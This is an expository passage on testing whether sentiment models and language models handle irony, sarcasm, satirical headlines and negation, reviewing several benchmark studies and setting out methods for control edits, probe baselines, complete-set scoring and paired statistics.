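One score rates the words alone, from -1 to 1, and a second rates how people would normally feel about the situation. Scores within 0.05 of zero count as neutral. If someone says "I just love getting stuck in traffic", the words are positive and the situation is negative, so the two scores have opposite signs. An edit to the evaluative words changes only the first score. The traffic sentence names the situation, but a reader of "What lovely weather" has to know what the weather is like to recognize the irony.

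The definition would count people who truly enjoy traffic as sarcastic, which is why Inoshita and Mizuno's system also estimates the speaker's intention. It misses ironic understatement, such as calling a blizzard "a little chilly", because both scores are negative.

Written text also lacks the speaker's tone of voice. In *Modeling Sarcastic Speech* (2025), a study of synthetic speech, wording and tone each helped listeners recognise sarcasm, and the two together helped most. Even people, therefore, probably cannot identify some sarcastic remarks from a transcript.

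To build a fair pair of texts for irony, a researcher can either keep the sentence and change the situation around it, or keep the intended meaning and rewrite the sentence literally.

### One remark in two situations

*(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs in which the situation changes. In one scenario, a teacher called John tells the principal, "This one is really sharp," about a new student who did poorly on her entrance exam. The model has to choose what John meant from four options. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave a probability of 0.99 to "The student is smart" and 0.002 to the correct answer, "The student is not very clever."

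The other half of the pair changes the exam result but keeps John's remark the same. If the student did very well, "This one is really sharp" means that she is smart, so John's opinion goes from negative to positive.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 50 ironic scenarios and rewrote each one so that the remark became sincere. They tested Mistral on 25 scenarios of each kind. On average, it gave the right meaning a probability of 0.95 in the sincere scenarios and 0.48 in the ironic ones. A model that took every remark literally would have scored near zero on the ironic scenarios, so Mistral recognised some of the irony.

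They then tried to improve the result by having the model first judge whether the remark was literal or ironic, and then interpret it accordingly. The probability of the right meaning rose above 0.8 in the ironic scenarios, but fell to 0.77 in the sincere ones, even with the best version of the method. The model now overestimated the likelihood of irony, giving "literal" an average probability of only 0.55 in the sincere scenarios. The average across all 50 test scenarios still rose from 0.73 to 0.85, but a test with only ironic scenarios would have exaggerated the gain.

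A weakness of these pairs is that the situation alone can reveal the answer. A student who did badly on an exam may well be "not very clever" whatever John says about her. One version of the method combined the model's reading of the remark with its prediction from the scenario alone. When the researchers removed that prediction, the average probability of the right meaning fell from 0.84 to 0.51. Some of the correct answers may therefore reflect the model's prediction of John's opinion, not its interpretation of his remark.

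### One meaning in plainer words

The other kind of pair needs a literal version of an ironic text. The text's author is the best person to write it because they know what they meant. In *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022) describe iSarcasmEval, a competition that used such pairs. They asked English-speaking Twitter users for one sarcastic post and three sincere ones from their own accounts. Each user also explained the sarcasm and rewrote that post to say the same thing literally.

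One ironic post begins "Gotta love people who follow you and unfollow". The author's literal rewording begins "I dislike people who follow me". Both express annoyance, so a sentiment model should give them similar negative scores. A model that takes the post literally would score it as positive because of "love". This test is the reverse of a one-word edit, because the wording changes a lot but the score should barely move.

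Earlier sarcasm datasets were labelled using hashtags such as #sarcasm or readers' guesses about what the author meant. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) separates the sarcasm an author intends from the sarcasm a reader perceives. The leading detection models of the time did worse on posts labelled by their authors than on the older datasets, which suggests that the older examples were biased or unusually obvious.

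The competition had three English tasks. The first two used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are sarcastic with the share of sarcastic texts that the system flags.

| Task | Simple guessing | BERT | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the 200 sarcastic texts among 1,400 (F1) | 0.25 | 0.348 | 0.605 |
| Name the kind of irony (average F1 over six kinds) | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.163 |
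| Pick the sarcastic text from a pair (accuracy) | 50% | 76.5% | 87.0% |

In the first two rows, "simple guessing" means labelling every text as sarcasm. The third task is much easier because the system only has to pick which of two texts is sarcastic.

The 87% is also not evidence that the winning system understood the sarcasm. *X-PuDu at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), the winning team's paper, gives the pair "Trying to know all this history tonight is gonna kill me" and "Trying to know all this history is going to be a challenge". The writer replaced "gonna" with "going to" and dropped "tonight", so a system could pick the right text by choosing the more casual one. The original is also an exaggeration that sounds negative, so a sentiment model could score both texts correctly without recognising any irony.

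A simple word-counting system got 49.5% on the pairs, but this score doesn't rule out such shortcuts. The organisers joined the two texts and had the system predict which came first. Word counts are the same in either order, so the system could hardly have done better than chance, however useful the wording was as a clue.

The scores for identifying the kind of irony are hard to interpret. The test texts include 180 examples of sarcasm and 49 of satire, but only 11 rhetorical questions and one understatement. Each kind counts equally towards the average, so the result on that one understatement determines a sixth of the score. The training data had only 25 examples of satire.

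Abu Farha and colleagues did not score sentiment, but their pairs would suit a sentiment test, especially those like "Gotta love", where the literal and intended opinions are opposites.

### Satirical headlines

Satirical newspapers imitate the form of ordinary news. According to *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"* (West and Horvitz, 2019), earlier research usually compared the average satirical headline with the average serious one. This mixes satire with other differences between the outlets, such as their topics, typical headline length and favourite phrases, so a classifier can learn to recognise the outlet without detecting humour.

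West and Horvitz wanted pairs of nearly identical headlines, one satirical and one serious. They doubted that searching the news for a serious match to each satirical headline would produce many pairs. Asking people to turn serious headlines into satire seemed too hard, since even the satirical newspaper *The Onion* accepted fewer than 3% of the 600 headlines its writers produced each week. Removing a joke is much easier than writing one, so they built an online game in which players turned satirical headlines into serious ones.

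In the game, one player turned "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" into "Bob Dylan diagnosed with bipolar disorder". Other players then rated how likely the new headline was to come from a serious outlet. Players scored best by convincing the raters while changing as few words as possible:

reward = √(average seriousness rating × share of words left unchanged)

Players made 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines from *The Onion*, and 33% of the edits changed a single word. Many edits failed to remove the joke. Of the 1,806 edited headlines with at least two ratings, 36% were judged serious by most of their raters and 32% satirical, and raters split evenly on the rest. West and Horvitz based their analysis on the 654 edits that had removed the joke. Most raters also mistook 10% of the unedited serious headlines for satire.

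When players changed only one phrase, they chose a noun phrase 89% of the time, although noun phrases make up 59% of the phrases in the headlines. The joke often depends on who or what the headline is about.

*Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) describes a larger collection of about 11,000 edited headlines from the game and compares language models with people at the same editing task. For *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* (2019), editors did the opposite and made serious headlines funny.

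Close pairs remove most differences in house style, but they still leave some shortcuts. *Getting Serious about Humor* includes a simple method that makes headlines serious by replacing improbable words with more predictable ones, building on an earlier finding that funny headlines are less predictable to language models. A model could therefore identify the satirical headline in many pairs by choosing the less predictable one, but it would then mistake strange but true news for satire.

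These headlines also provide little evidence about sentiment. Replacing "God" with "Bob Dylan" removes the joke, but it doesn't turn criticism into praise. A sentiment test would need people to label whom each satirical headline criticises and how harshly.

### Seven types of sarcasm

Song and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 did about as well as humans on sentiment but had trouble detecting sarcasm. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at this weakness. The researchers took 690 lines of dialogue from an existing collection and gave each sarcastic line one of seven types. "Polite" sarcasm, for example, is an insincere compliment, and "deadpan" sarcasm has an emotionless tone. Four people labelled every line, and a fifth relabelled them all as a check.

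They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Claude had the best accuracy, 57.1%, with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. Gemini had the best average F1 across the types, 0.366, with a prompt that asked for the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the line, and then whether the two clashed. Such a clash is close to Inoshita and Mizuno's definition of sarcasm, with emotions in place of positive and negative scores.

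The table shows how often Claude and the fifth annotator matched the agreed label.

| Label | Claude, step-by-step prompt | Claude, emotion prompt | Fifth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 6.1% | 9.1% | 39.4% |
| Polite | 10.3% | 33.3% | 57.3% |
| Manic | 20.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Obnoxious | 24.6% | 39.1% | 67.1% |
| Raging | 25.0% | 41.7% | 71.4% |
| Self-deprecating | 26.1% | 34.8% | 87.0% |
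| Deadpan | 33.0% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Not sarcastic | 91.2% | 66.4% | 95.0% |

Claude's 57.1% is not far above the 50.9% that a model would score by always answering "not sarcastic" if the set had 351 sincere lines, which would fit Claude's percentages. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude gave the right type for only about 22% of the sarcastic lines. The emotion prompt raised this to about 38%, but Claude then mislabelled a third of the sincere lines. In the scenarios about John and others, Mistral likewise detected more irony but also reported it where there was none.

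Some of these failures matter little for sentiment. A model that mistakes brooding sarcasm for deadpan sarcasm can still detect that the speaker is unhappy. Misclassifying sincere lines as sarcasm is a bigger concern. In one example, a character teases a friend with "Like you, you big liar!", and every model labeled it obnoxious sarcasm. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the models giving more weight to surface markers such as exaggeration than to the playful tone of the exchange.

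The fifth annotator's results also limit what a model could achieve, because if trained people agree on brooding sarcasm only 39% of the time, a model can't reliably match the label either.

### Comparing ratings instead of labels

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked people and models for ratings instead of yes-or-no labels. They wrote or collected 240 sentences in six categories, including sarcasm, idioms and slang. Half were versions altered to remove the sarcasm, idiom or other feature. For example, the sarcastic "I love your shirt, for now" became "I love your shirt".

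Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic, positive or concerning, and 211 students answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The models answered the same questions. Bollepally and colleagues then made two comparisons:

- Surface similarity is the correlation between the average human and model ratings across the 40 questions.
- Representational similarity treats a sentence's 40 ratings as a point in space, measures the distance between every two sentences, and correlates the human distances with the model's. It is high if people and the model find the same sentences alike.

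GPT-4's ratings were closest to people's, with surface correlations mostly between 0.60 and 0.90 across the categories. Agreement was generally lower for the distances, especially for figurative sentences. For sarcastic sentences in the first test, the distances from Llama-3.2-3B were almost uncorrelated with the human ones (0.007). Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters differed little from one another, so size alone didn't bring a model closer to people.

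The second measure's name is misleading, because the "representations" are built from the models' answers. Bollepally and colleagues did not look at the models' internal vectors, so the study can't show how a model processes sarcasm. The answers also depended on the prompt, and generally agreed more with people's when the researchers told the models to stay within the scale and justify each rating in one sentence.

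The shirt pair shows that a small edit can have a large effect when the irony is in the words. "For now" undercuts the compliment, so a model could detect the sarcasm from that phrase alone.

### Typical wording and the 2021 question

BERT's success on the 2021 "satire" sentence, "How can they possibly make a movie like that", is consistent with the failures in later studies, because the sentence contains no praise that a model could misclassify as positive. In the scheme that Abu Farha and colleagues used, the sentence fits "rhetorical question" much better than "satire", which appears to support its target while mocking it.

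The typical wording of complaints may explain that success. *Pragmatic Perspective on Assessing Implicit Meaning Interpretation in Sentiment Analysis Models* (Mustafin, 2025) shows how strong such an effect can be. Mustafin gave four sentiment classifiers 12 sentences containing the phrase "barely louder than" and changed only the things compared. "This speaker is barely louder than my phone" is a complaint, while "The car engine is barely louder than a fridge" is praise, because people want quiet engines. Mustafin expected positive ratings for four of the sentences, but none of the 48 ratings was positive. The classifiers even rated "The fish is barely louder than a parrot" as negative, so the phrase itself seems to have determined the ratings.

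The test is tiny, and Mustafin presents it as an illustration. The classifiers are much smaller than current language models. But two of them are versions of BERT, and they learned sentiment from labelled texts, as the 2021 probe did, so they are a fair guide to what that probe might do.

Vectors from larger models can also reflect whether a question is rhetorical. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on vectors from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones, using 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random rhetorical question above a random sincere one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on one site and tested on the other still reached 0.7 to 0.8.

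That looks like evidence of a general signal for rhetorical questions, but the probes from the two sites mostly picked out different texts. Yao and colleagues compared the 20% of texts that each probe rated most rhetorical. The overlap, measured as texts on both lists divided by texts on either, was often below 0.2. In Qwen, the Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments built around questions, while the Twitter direction gave them to short, punchy ones. The Reddit passage that the Twitter direction scored second highest contained the sincere question "why would they even try", from someone who wanted a legal dispute explained. Yao and colleagues attribute the high score to the question's form.

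The 2021 probe may have responded to "how can they possibly" in the same way. Evidence from other film reviews suggests that real irony is harder. *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) examines reviews that five classifiers using BERT's vectors all got wrong. Human evaluators attributed more than 23% of the errors in film reviews to sarcasm. This figure doesn't measure how often the classifiers fail on sarcastic reviews, and the evaluators also found many wrong labels, but it does show that classifying sentiment correctly from these vectors is difficult when a reviewer's words and opinion differ.

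One could test the explanation by putting the 2021 question after two different openings. The question expresses amazement after "They had forty dollars and a borrowed camera" and exasperation after "They had the best cast in the world and a huge budget". One should count only the probe's votes for the words in the question, or the opening would influence the total directly. If those votes were equally negative in both cases, typical wording would better explain the 2021 result. If they were clearly more positive after the first opening, BERT would have used the situation to interpret the question.

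## How to control and score such tests

A single edited sentence, such as the 2021 "satire" question, rarely shows why a model succeeded or failed. A sound test needs many sentences, edits that change only one thing, baselines for the probe, and a scoring rule that a crude model would fail.

### Sentences and ratings

Suppose a researcher picks 20 positive and 20 negative adjectives and puts each one into ten sentence frames, such as "This is a ___ movie" and "The service was ___". Each combination needs a plain version, one with "not", and one with a neutral word in place of "not", for a total of 1,200 sentences.

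The adjectives should range from weak to strong, because "not" shifts people's ratings of strong words more than those of weak words. Some should be rare, so that a model is unlikely to have learned the negated phrase as a unit. The sentence frames should allow "not" to be inserted without any other change, which rules out "I found the hotel ___".

People need to rate every edited sentence, since no simple rule predicts how much "not" changes a particular word's sentiment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used twice as many sets of four as they had terms, and ten annotators judged each set. At that rate, 1,200 sentences would take 2,400 sets and 24,000 answers. A researcher who can't afford this could have people rate only the sentences from three frames, which takes 7,200 answers and still covers every version of every adjective. No set should contain two versions of the same sentence, because people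 rate a negated phrase differently when they see it beside its other versions.

If a program writes the edited sentences, people have to check them. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph (for example, by negating a verb) and generates a new sentence from the result. It keeps the new sentence only if another model predicts with more than 90% confidence that it contradicts the original. Two people each checked 200 of the remaining pairs. They judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of the pairs, but that the new sentence was less fluent in 34% to 45%. A sentiment model might score a sentence lower just because it is awkward, so raters should also judge how natural each sentence sounds.

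The sentences used to build a probe or find a direction have to be different from the ones that test it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* splits its 350 sentence pairs per language into 150 for finding the direction for "not", 100 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test. A sentiment test should also keep each adjective in only one of these sets, so that a probe can't pass by memorizing that "dreadful" is negative.

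### Control edits

Adding "not" negates a phrase, but it also makes the sentence a word longer and changes which words are next to each other. A control edit makes the same incidental changes without the negation. For example, "This is also a good movie" has as many words as "This is not a good movie", and "also" is short and common. No neutral word matches "not" exactly in length and frequency, so it is safer to use several and check with human ratings which ones are neutral enough. The effect of negation is then the change from adding "not" minus the change from adding the control word.

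The subtraction matters if any extra word makes a model less confident. Suppose "also" moves the score for "good" from 0.6 to 0.4 and the score for "bad" from -0.6 to -0.4, and "not" does the same. Without the control, "not" appears to lower "good" and raise "bad", as it should, but subtracting the effect of "also" shows that negation has no effect of its own.

A control word also makes activation patching easier. The "also" and "not" sentences line up word by word, so each vector in one run has a counterpart in the other, as long as the model doesn't split either word into pieces.

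Intensifiers need a different control, because few adverbs can stand before an adjective without changing its strength. One option is to compare "a truly good movie" with "a fairly good movie". If a probe scores both higher than "a good movie", it is probably reacting to the presence of an adverb rather than its meaning.

In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) used a wider range of control edits to test sentence encoders, which compute one vector for a whole sentence. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and edited each one in six ways. In a sentence that ends in "illegal", for example, four of the edits replaced that word with a synonym ("illegitimate"), an antonym ("legal"), an unrelated word that BERT suggested ("here") or a misspelling ("illiegal"). The other two negated the sentence, each in a different place.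 To make similarity scores comparable across 60 encoders, they compared each encoder's scores with its average similarity for 250,000 random sentence pairs.

Negation scores are easier to interpret alongside scores for other edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, because a similarity of 0.9 between a sentence and its negation means little by itself. Most encoders trained on a very broad mix of sentence pairs rated a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a version with a synonym. Encoders trained on questions and answers were also insensitive to negation, probably because a statement and its negation can both answer the same question. Most encoders trained on paraphrases were very sensitive to it.

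A poorly chosen control can make an ordinary result look impressive. In Karwa and Singh's study, a classifier using the most informative of BERT's dimensions scored 93% on negation pairs, 99% on intensifier pairs, and 50%, or chance, on control pairs of unrelated sentences. That control is weak because unrelated sentences contain no consistent edit to detect. On synonym pairs, such as "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing", the classifier told the first sentences from the second 70% of the time, although the meaning had hardly changed. Pairs with an added neutral word would be an even stricter control, and a classifier might do as well on them as on the intensifier pairs.

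### Matched sets for double negation

A test of double negation needs versions of the sentence that each keep only one of the two negations, plus a sentence whose two negations don't interact. The table shows how four kinds of model would label these sentences.

| Sentence | Ignores "not" | Treats any "not" as negative | Counts negators, and two cancel | Applies each negator in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
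| "I think it's good" | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| "I think it's not good" | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| "I don't think it's good" | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| "I don't think it's not good" | positive | negative | positive | wherever people rate it |
| "I haven't finished it, but it's not good" | positive | negative | positive | negative |

The counting model fails on the last row, where it would score a clear complaint as praise. The sentences differ in length, so a careful researcher would pad the shorter ones with neutral words.

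### Lexical overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of words two sentences have in common. One way to measure it is to divide the number of words that appear in both sentences by the number that appear in either. "This is a good movie" and "This is not a good movie" share five of their six distinct words, an overlap of 83%. "I enjoyed watching that film" shares no words with the first sentence but is much closer to it in meaning than the second is.

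Word overlap can ruin a test that compares vector similarity. Test writers usually create opposites with a small edit and paraphrases by rewriting the whole sentence. An encoder that responds mainly to shared words will then produce more similar vectors for the opposites than for the paraphrases.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this problem on short texts such as software and clinical instructions. Opposites made by small edits shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full paraphrases shared about 6%. Frias tested nine sentence encoder configurations on two tasks, giving 18 cells (combinations of configuration and task). The score was the AUROC, here the probability that a random pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a random pair with opposite meanings. A perfect encoder scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and an encoder that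 always gets the order backwards scores 0.

Frias compared the lightly edited opposites with the full paraphrases and found an AUROC of exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 cells and at most 0.040 in the rest. Taken at face value, this means encoders consistently confuse agreement with contradiction.

Frias then used a balanced 2 × 2 design, which varies meaning and overlap separately. A version for sentiment could look like this:

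| Compared with "This is a good movie" | Many shared words | No shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentiment | "This is also a good movie" | "I enjoyed watching that film" |
| Opposite sentiment | "This is not a good movie" | "I regretted watching that film" |

The naive comparison sets the bottom left cell against the top right one, so meaning and word overlap change together. The balanced design compares the two sentences within each column. In this design, the same encoders scored between 0.440 and 0.815, so some were no better than guessing and others were fairly good at recognising opposites. The two strongest scored 0.79 to 0.90 when Frias compared full reversals with paraphrases that also shared about 72% of their words.

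Uncontrolled overlap also misled Frias, who first found that reversing an instruction moved its vector less than rewording it did in all 180 comparisons. Once Frias held overlap constant, reversing moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The balanced test has only ten pairs in each of its four groups per task, one person labelled them, and a single model generated the texts, so the scores of individual encoders are imprecise. But the rise from nearly zero to 0.440 or more in every cell is too large and consistent to be due to sampling chance.

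In Sentence Smith, Li and colleagues found that word overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase can change which encoder looks best. They tested whether 29 encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a version with a changed meaning. Paraphrases in one collection shared most of their words with the original (0.9 on a simple word-based similarity measure), while those in the other shared far fewer (0.4). Every encoder scored lower on the second collection. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, ranked highest on the first collection with 0.97 but 20th on the second with 0.54.

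A sentiment probe avoids part of this problem because it scores each sentence separately instead of comparing two vectors. Overlap still matters when comparing one-word edits with free rewordings, such as the literal versions that Twitter users wrote of their own sarcastic posts. If a probe's score changes more between a post and its rewording than between "good" and "not good", the reason could be that more words changed.

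### Baselines for a probe

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with what the same probe could achieve where there is no composition to detect. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparent responses to the emotions in the photographs because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for sentiment. A simple probe, trained on the vectors that a BERT with random weights produced for 300 film-review sentences, still labelled sentiment better than chance.

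Even an untrained model gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that sentences containing "awful" are usually negative. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar effect in newer models. On a test of whether a model's dimensions separate groups of related words, three untrained models scored 0.60 to 0.68, where guessing would get 0.50, and the trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84. A probe on a trained model should therefore beat the same probe on an untrained copy, not just 50%.

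Static vectors are the next baseline, since they did well on the film reviews in the 2021 study without any information about context. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a related control, a classifier given only the words of the text, which the probes beat at most layers in three of the five models. In the four-sentence design, a probe on static vectors can't get all four sentences of a set right, so the share of sets a probe gets entirely right is a better comparison than its overall accuracy.

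Tests that use a sentiment direction also need more than one random direction for comparison. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compares a learned direction with 500 random ones. The learned direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variation in the vectors, more than any random direction did. In a further check, erasing a direction learned from scrambled labels left a probe's performance almost unchanged.

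*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known way to test whether a probe has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words by part of speech, using vectors from the older model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "movie" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word.

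A linear probe, which only multiplies by a matrix and adds constants, got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two tasks, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network was only 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

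For sentiment, one could give each adjective a random label, so that, for example, "lovely" always counts as negative and "dreadful" as positive. If the probe learns these labels and applies them correctly in new sentence frames, its accuracy on the true labels could also come from memorising adjectives.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so the two tasks differ in more than randomness. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which is not how language works. The method can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison,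 although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

Control labels are most useful when they preserve the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on vectors from different positions in a chain of reasoning. Position alone could reveal part of the answer, so the paper shuffles the true labels only among vectors from the same position. The control probe could therefore learn only which positions tended to succeed, and all 50 main probes beat it.

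If the suspected shortcut in a sentiment test is the word "not", one could shuffle the labels among the sentences that contain "not", and separately among those that don't. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that most sentences with "not" are negative. If the real probe did no better than the control on those sentences, it would have detected the word without showing that it could read the word's effect on sentiment.

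The test should use many scrambled versions, because a single one could score unusually high or low. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 100 random pairings in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* to test how closely sentence vectors matched the concepts in the sentences. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 scrambled versions are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, since the smallest possible value with 20 is 1/21.

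Researchers who try every layer and several directions should also count every test they run. Twelve layers and five directions make 60 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be about 95%.

### Scoring an invented example

The scores in this table are invented, except for the human averages in the last row, which come from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings of phrases with negators. All scores run from -1 to 1.

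| | good | not good | bad | not bad | Effect of "not" on "good" | Effect of "not" on "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.60 | -0.30 | -0.60 | -0.80 | -0.90 | -0.20 |
| Model Y | 0.60 | -0.35 | -0.55 | 0.20 | -0.95 | 0.75 |
| Human average | | | | | -0.926 | 0.791 |

Both models get "not good" right and are within 0.03 of the human average for the effect of "not" on "good". A test with only positive adjectives would therefore show no meaningful difference between them. But adding "not" to "bad" lowers the score in model X and raises it in model Y.

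The next table shows the same results scored in five ways. A "not bad" score above zero counts as positive. The correlation uses human scores for the four phrases, calculated by adding the average effects to starting scores of 0.60 and -0.60.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| "Not" moves the score in the right direction | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Complete sets correct | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
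| Average error in the size of the effect | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Model X looks best on accuracy, the usual measure. A model that treats "not" as a negative word always gets three of the four labels right.

The test has to check the direction in which "not" moves each word, as well as whether it moves "good" and "bad" by different amounts. A model that adds up word scores would move both by the same amount, so Model X passes the second check, with shifts of -0.90 for "good" and -0.20 for "bad". But "bad" starts at -0.60 and can fall by at most 0.40 before it reaches the end of the scale, so "not" could be a purely negative signal in Model X and still move "bad" less than "good".

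Scoring only the direction of a shift is too lenient, because a model that moved "good" from 0.60 to 0.59 and "bad" from -0.60 to -0.59 would pass. The models Zhou and colleagues tested nearly always shifted towards the right answer, but often not far enough to prefer it. One could require a shift of at least 0.069, the least perceptible difference, and also report the average error in the size of the shift.

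The human averages cover many words and several negators, so they are only a rough guide to "not good" and "not bad". A real test would use each sentence's own rating instead.

### Credit for complete sets

Counting a set as correct only if the model gets every sentence right gives crude strategies low scores. A model that guesses between positive and negative gets all four sentences of a set right once in 16 tries on average, and a model that ignores "not" or treats it as negative never does. Under the rule in the Build It Break It competition, by contrast, a system avoided the penalty if it got both sentences of a pair wrong.

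Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) report results on NevIR, a search test that scores complete sets, in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. Each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and a different document is relevant to each query. A system gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gets 25%. MPNet, a strong general encoder, got 8.1%, probably because it tended to prefer the same document for both queries and so got one ranking wrong. Scoring the queries one at a time could have given it as much as 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After further training on negated and hedged sentences, the same encoder got 40.6% on complete sets.

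CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation, uses a similar rule. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) explains that each question comes with the original passage and three edited versions: a paraphrase, one that changes what the negation applies to, and one without the negation. The "group consistency" score measures how often a system answers correctly for all four passages.

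With complete-set scoring, one doubtful label, such as that of a phrase people rate close to zero, can make a model fail a whole set. This scoring therefore works best on sentences that people clearly rate as positive or negative. For the rest, it is fairer to measure the direction and size of the change in sentiment.

### Correlation with human scores

A rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of sentences matches people's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It doesn't require a cut-off between positive and negative, but it can be high even when the model gets negated sentences wrong.

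In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) used the mean-difference method to find a sentiment direction, then tested it on fiction, hymns, Facebook posts and other texts. Its rank correlations with human scores were between 0.64 and 0.70, even when the direction came from a different collection of texts. This is a good result for ordinary sentences, but a method that captured only the sentiment of individual words might do nearly as well, as the static vectors did on film reviews.

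They also found that the sentences formed a curve, the "banana" in the title, with neutral sentences lying off the straight line between positive and negative ones. This matters for negation because people place many negated phrases near the middle of the scale, where a straight sentiment direction fits worst.

A test of composition should correlate the changes in score that negation causes, instead of the scores. Each adjective's change is the negated sentence's score minus the plain sentence's, calculated for both the model and the human raters. Positive and negative adjectives need separate correlations, because in a combined list a model can get a high correlation just by lowering the score of every positive adjective and raising that of every negative one, without capturing any difference between "never easy" and "never good". Correlation also ignores scale, so a model whose changes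 are all half as large as people's can still reach 1. The average size of the model's errors would reveal this.

### How many sentences are enough

The 2021 claim about double negation is based on one test sentence, on which BERT failed, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on such sentences runs from 2.5% to 100%. A model that failed on only one double negation in 40 would still have a 2.5% chance of failing on the one the experimenter picked. With 50 failures in 100 sentences, the interval would be about 40% to 60%.

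Ten sentence frames with the adjective "dreadful" aren't ten independent tests, because a model that has learned the wrong sentiment for "dreadful" will probably fail on all ten. It is safer to average each adjective's scores over the frames and treat the result as one observation than to count each sentence separately.

Edited sentences come in pairs, and the statistics should use the pairing. Suppose a model labels 100 double negations and 100 matched sentences whose two negations don't interact. It gets both sentences right in 55 pairs, both wrong in 30, only the double negation wrong in 12, and only the matched sentence wrong in 3.

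The 85 pairs with the same result on both sides don't show which kind is harder, so the test uses only the other 15. If the two kinds were equally hard, each of those 15 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035). This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Comparing the two error rates, 42% and 33%, as if the sentences were unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.19, so ignoring the pairing would hide the difference.

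Ignoring the pairs can also make evidence look too strong. In Frias's naive comparison, ten opposites and ten paraphrases came from the same ten starting sentences. A perfect separation has a p-value of about 0.002 if the test accounts for this pairing, but about 0.00001 if it treats all 20 as unrelated.

When the model gives scores instead of labels, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Karwa and Singh used on BERT's dimensions, serves a similar purpose. It ranks the pairs by the size of the change and checks whether the larger changes tend to go one way. With 1,000 pairs, however, even a tiny but consistent shift can give a very small p-value, so the p-value should appear next to the average size of the change, ideally with a confidence interval.

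### What a readout, an intervention and an answer can establish

A successful readout, such as a probe that scores "not bad" above "bad", shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. If the baselines fail on the same sentences, the information doesn't come from single words or from the probe's own learning. A failed readout is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because it may be in another layer or at another word.

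An intervention can show that the output depends on the part of the model the researcher changed. For negation, one could run "This is also a good movie", copy in some of the vectors from "This is not a good movie", and check whether the sentiment score falls. If the copied vectors carry negation, the score should rise when the test is repeated with "bad" in place of "good". If it falls both times, they carry a general negative signal instead.

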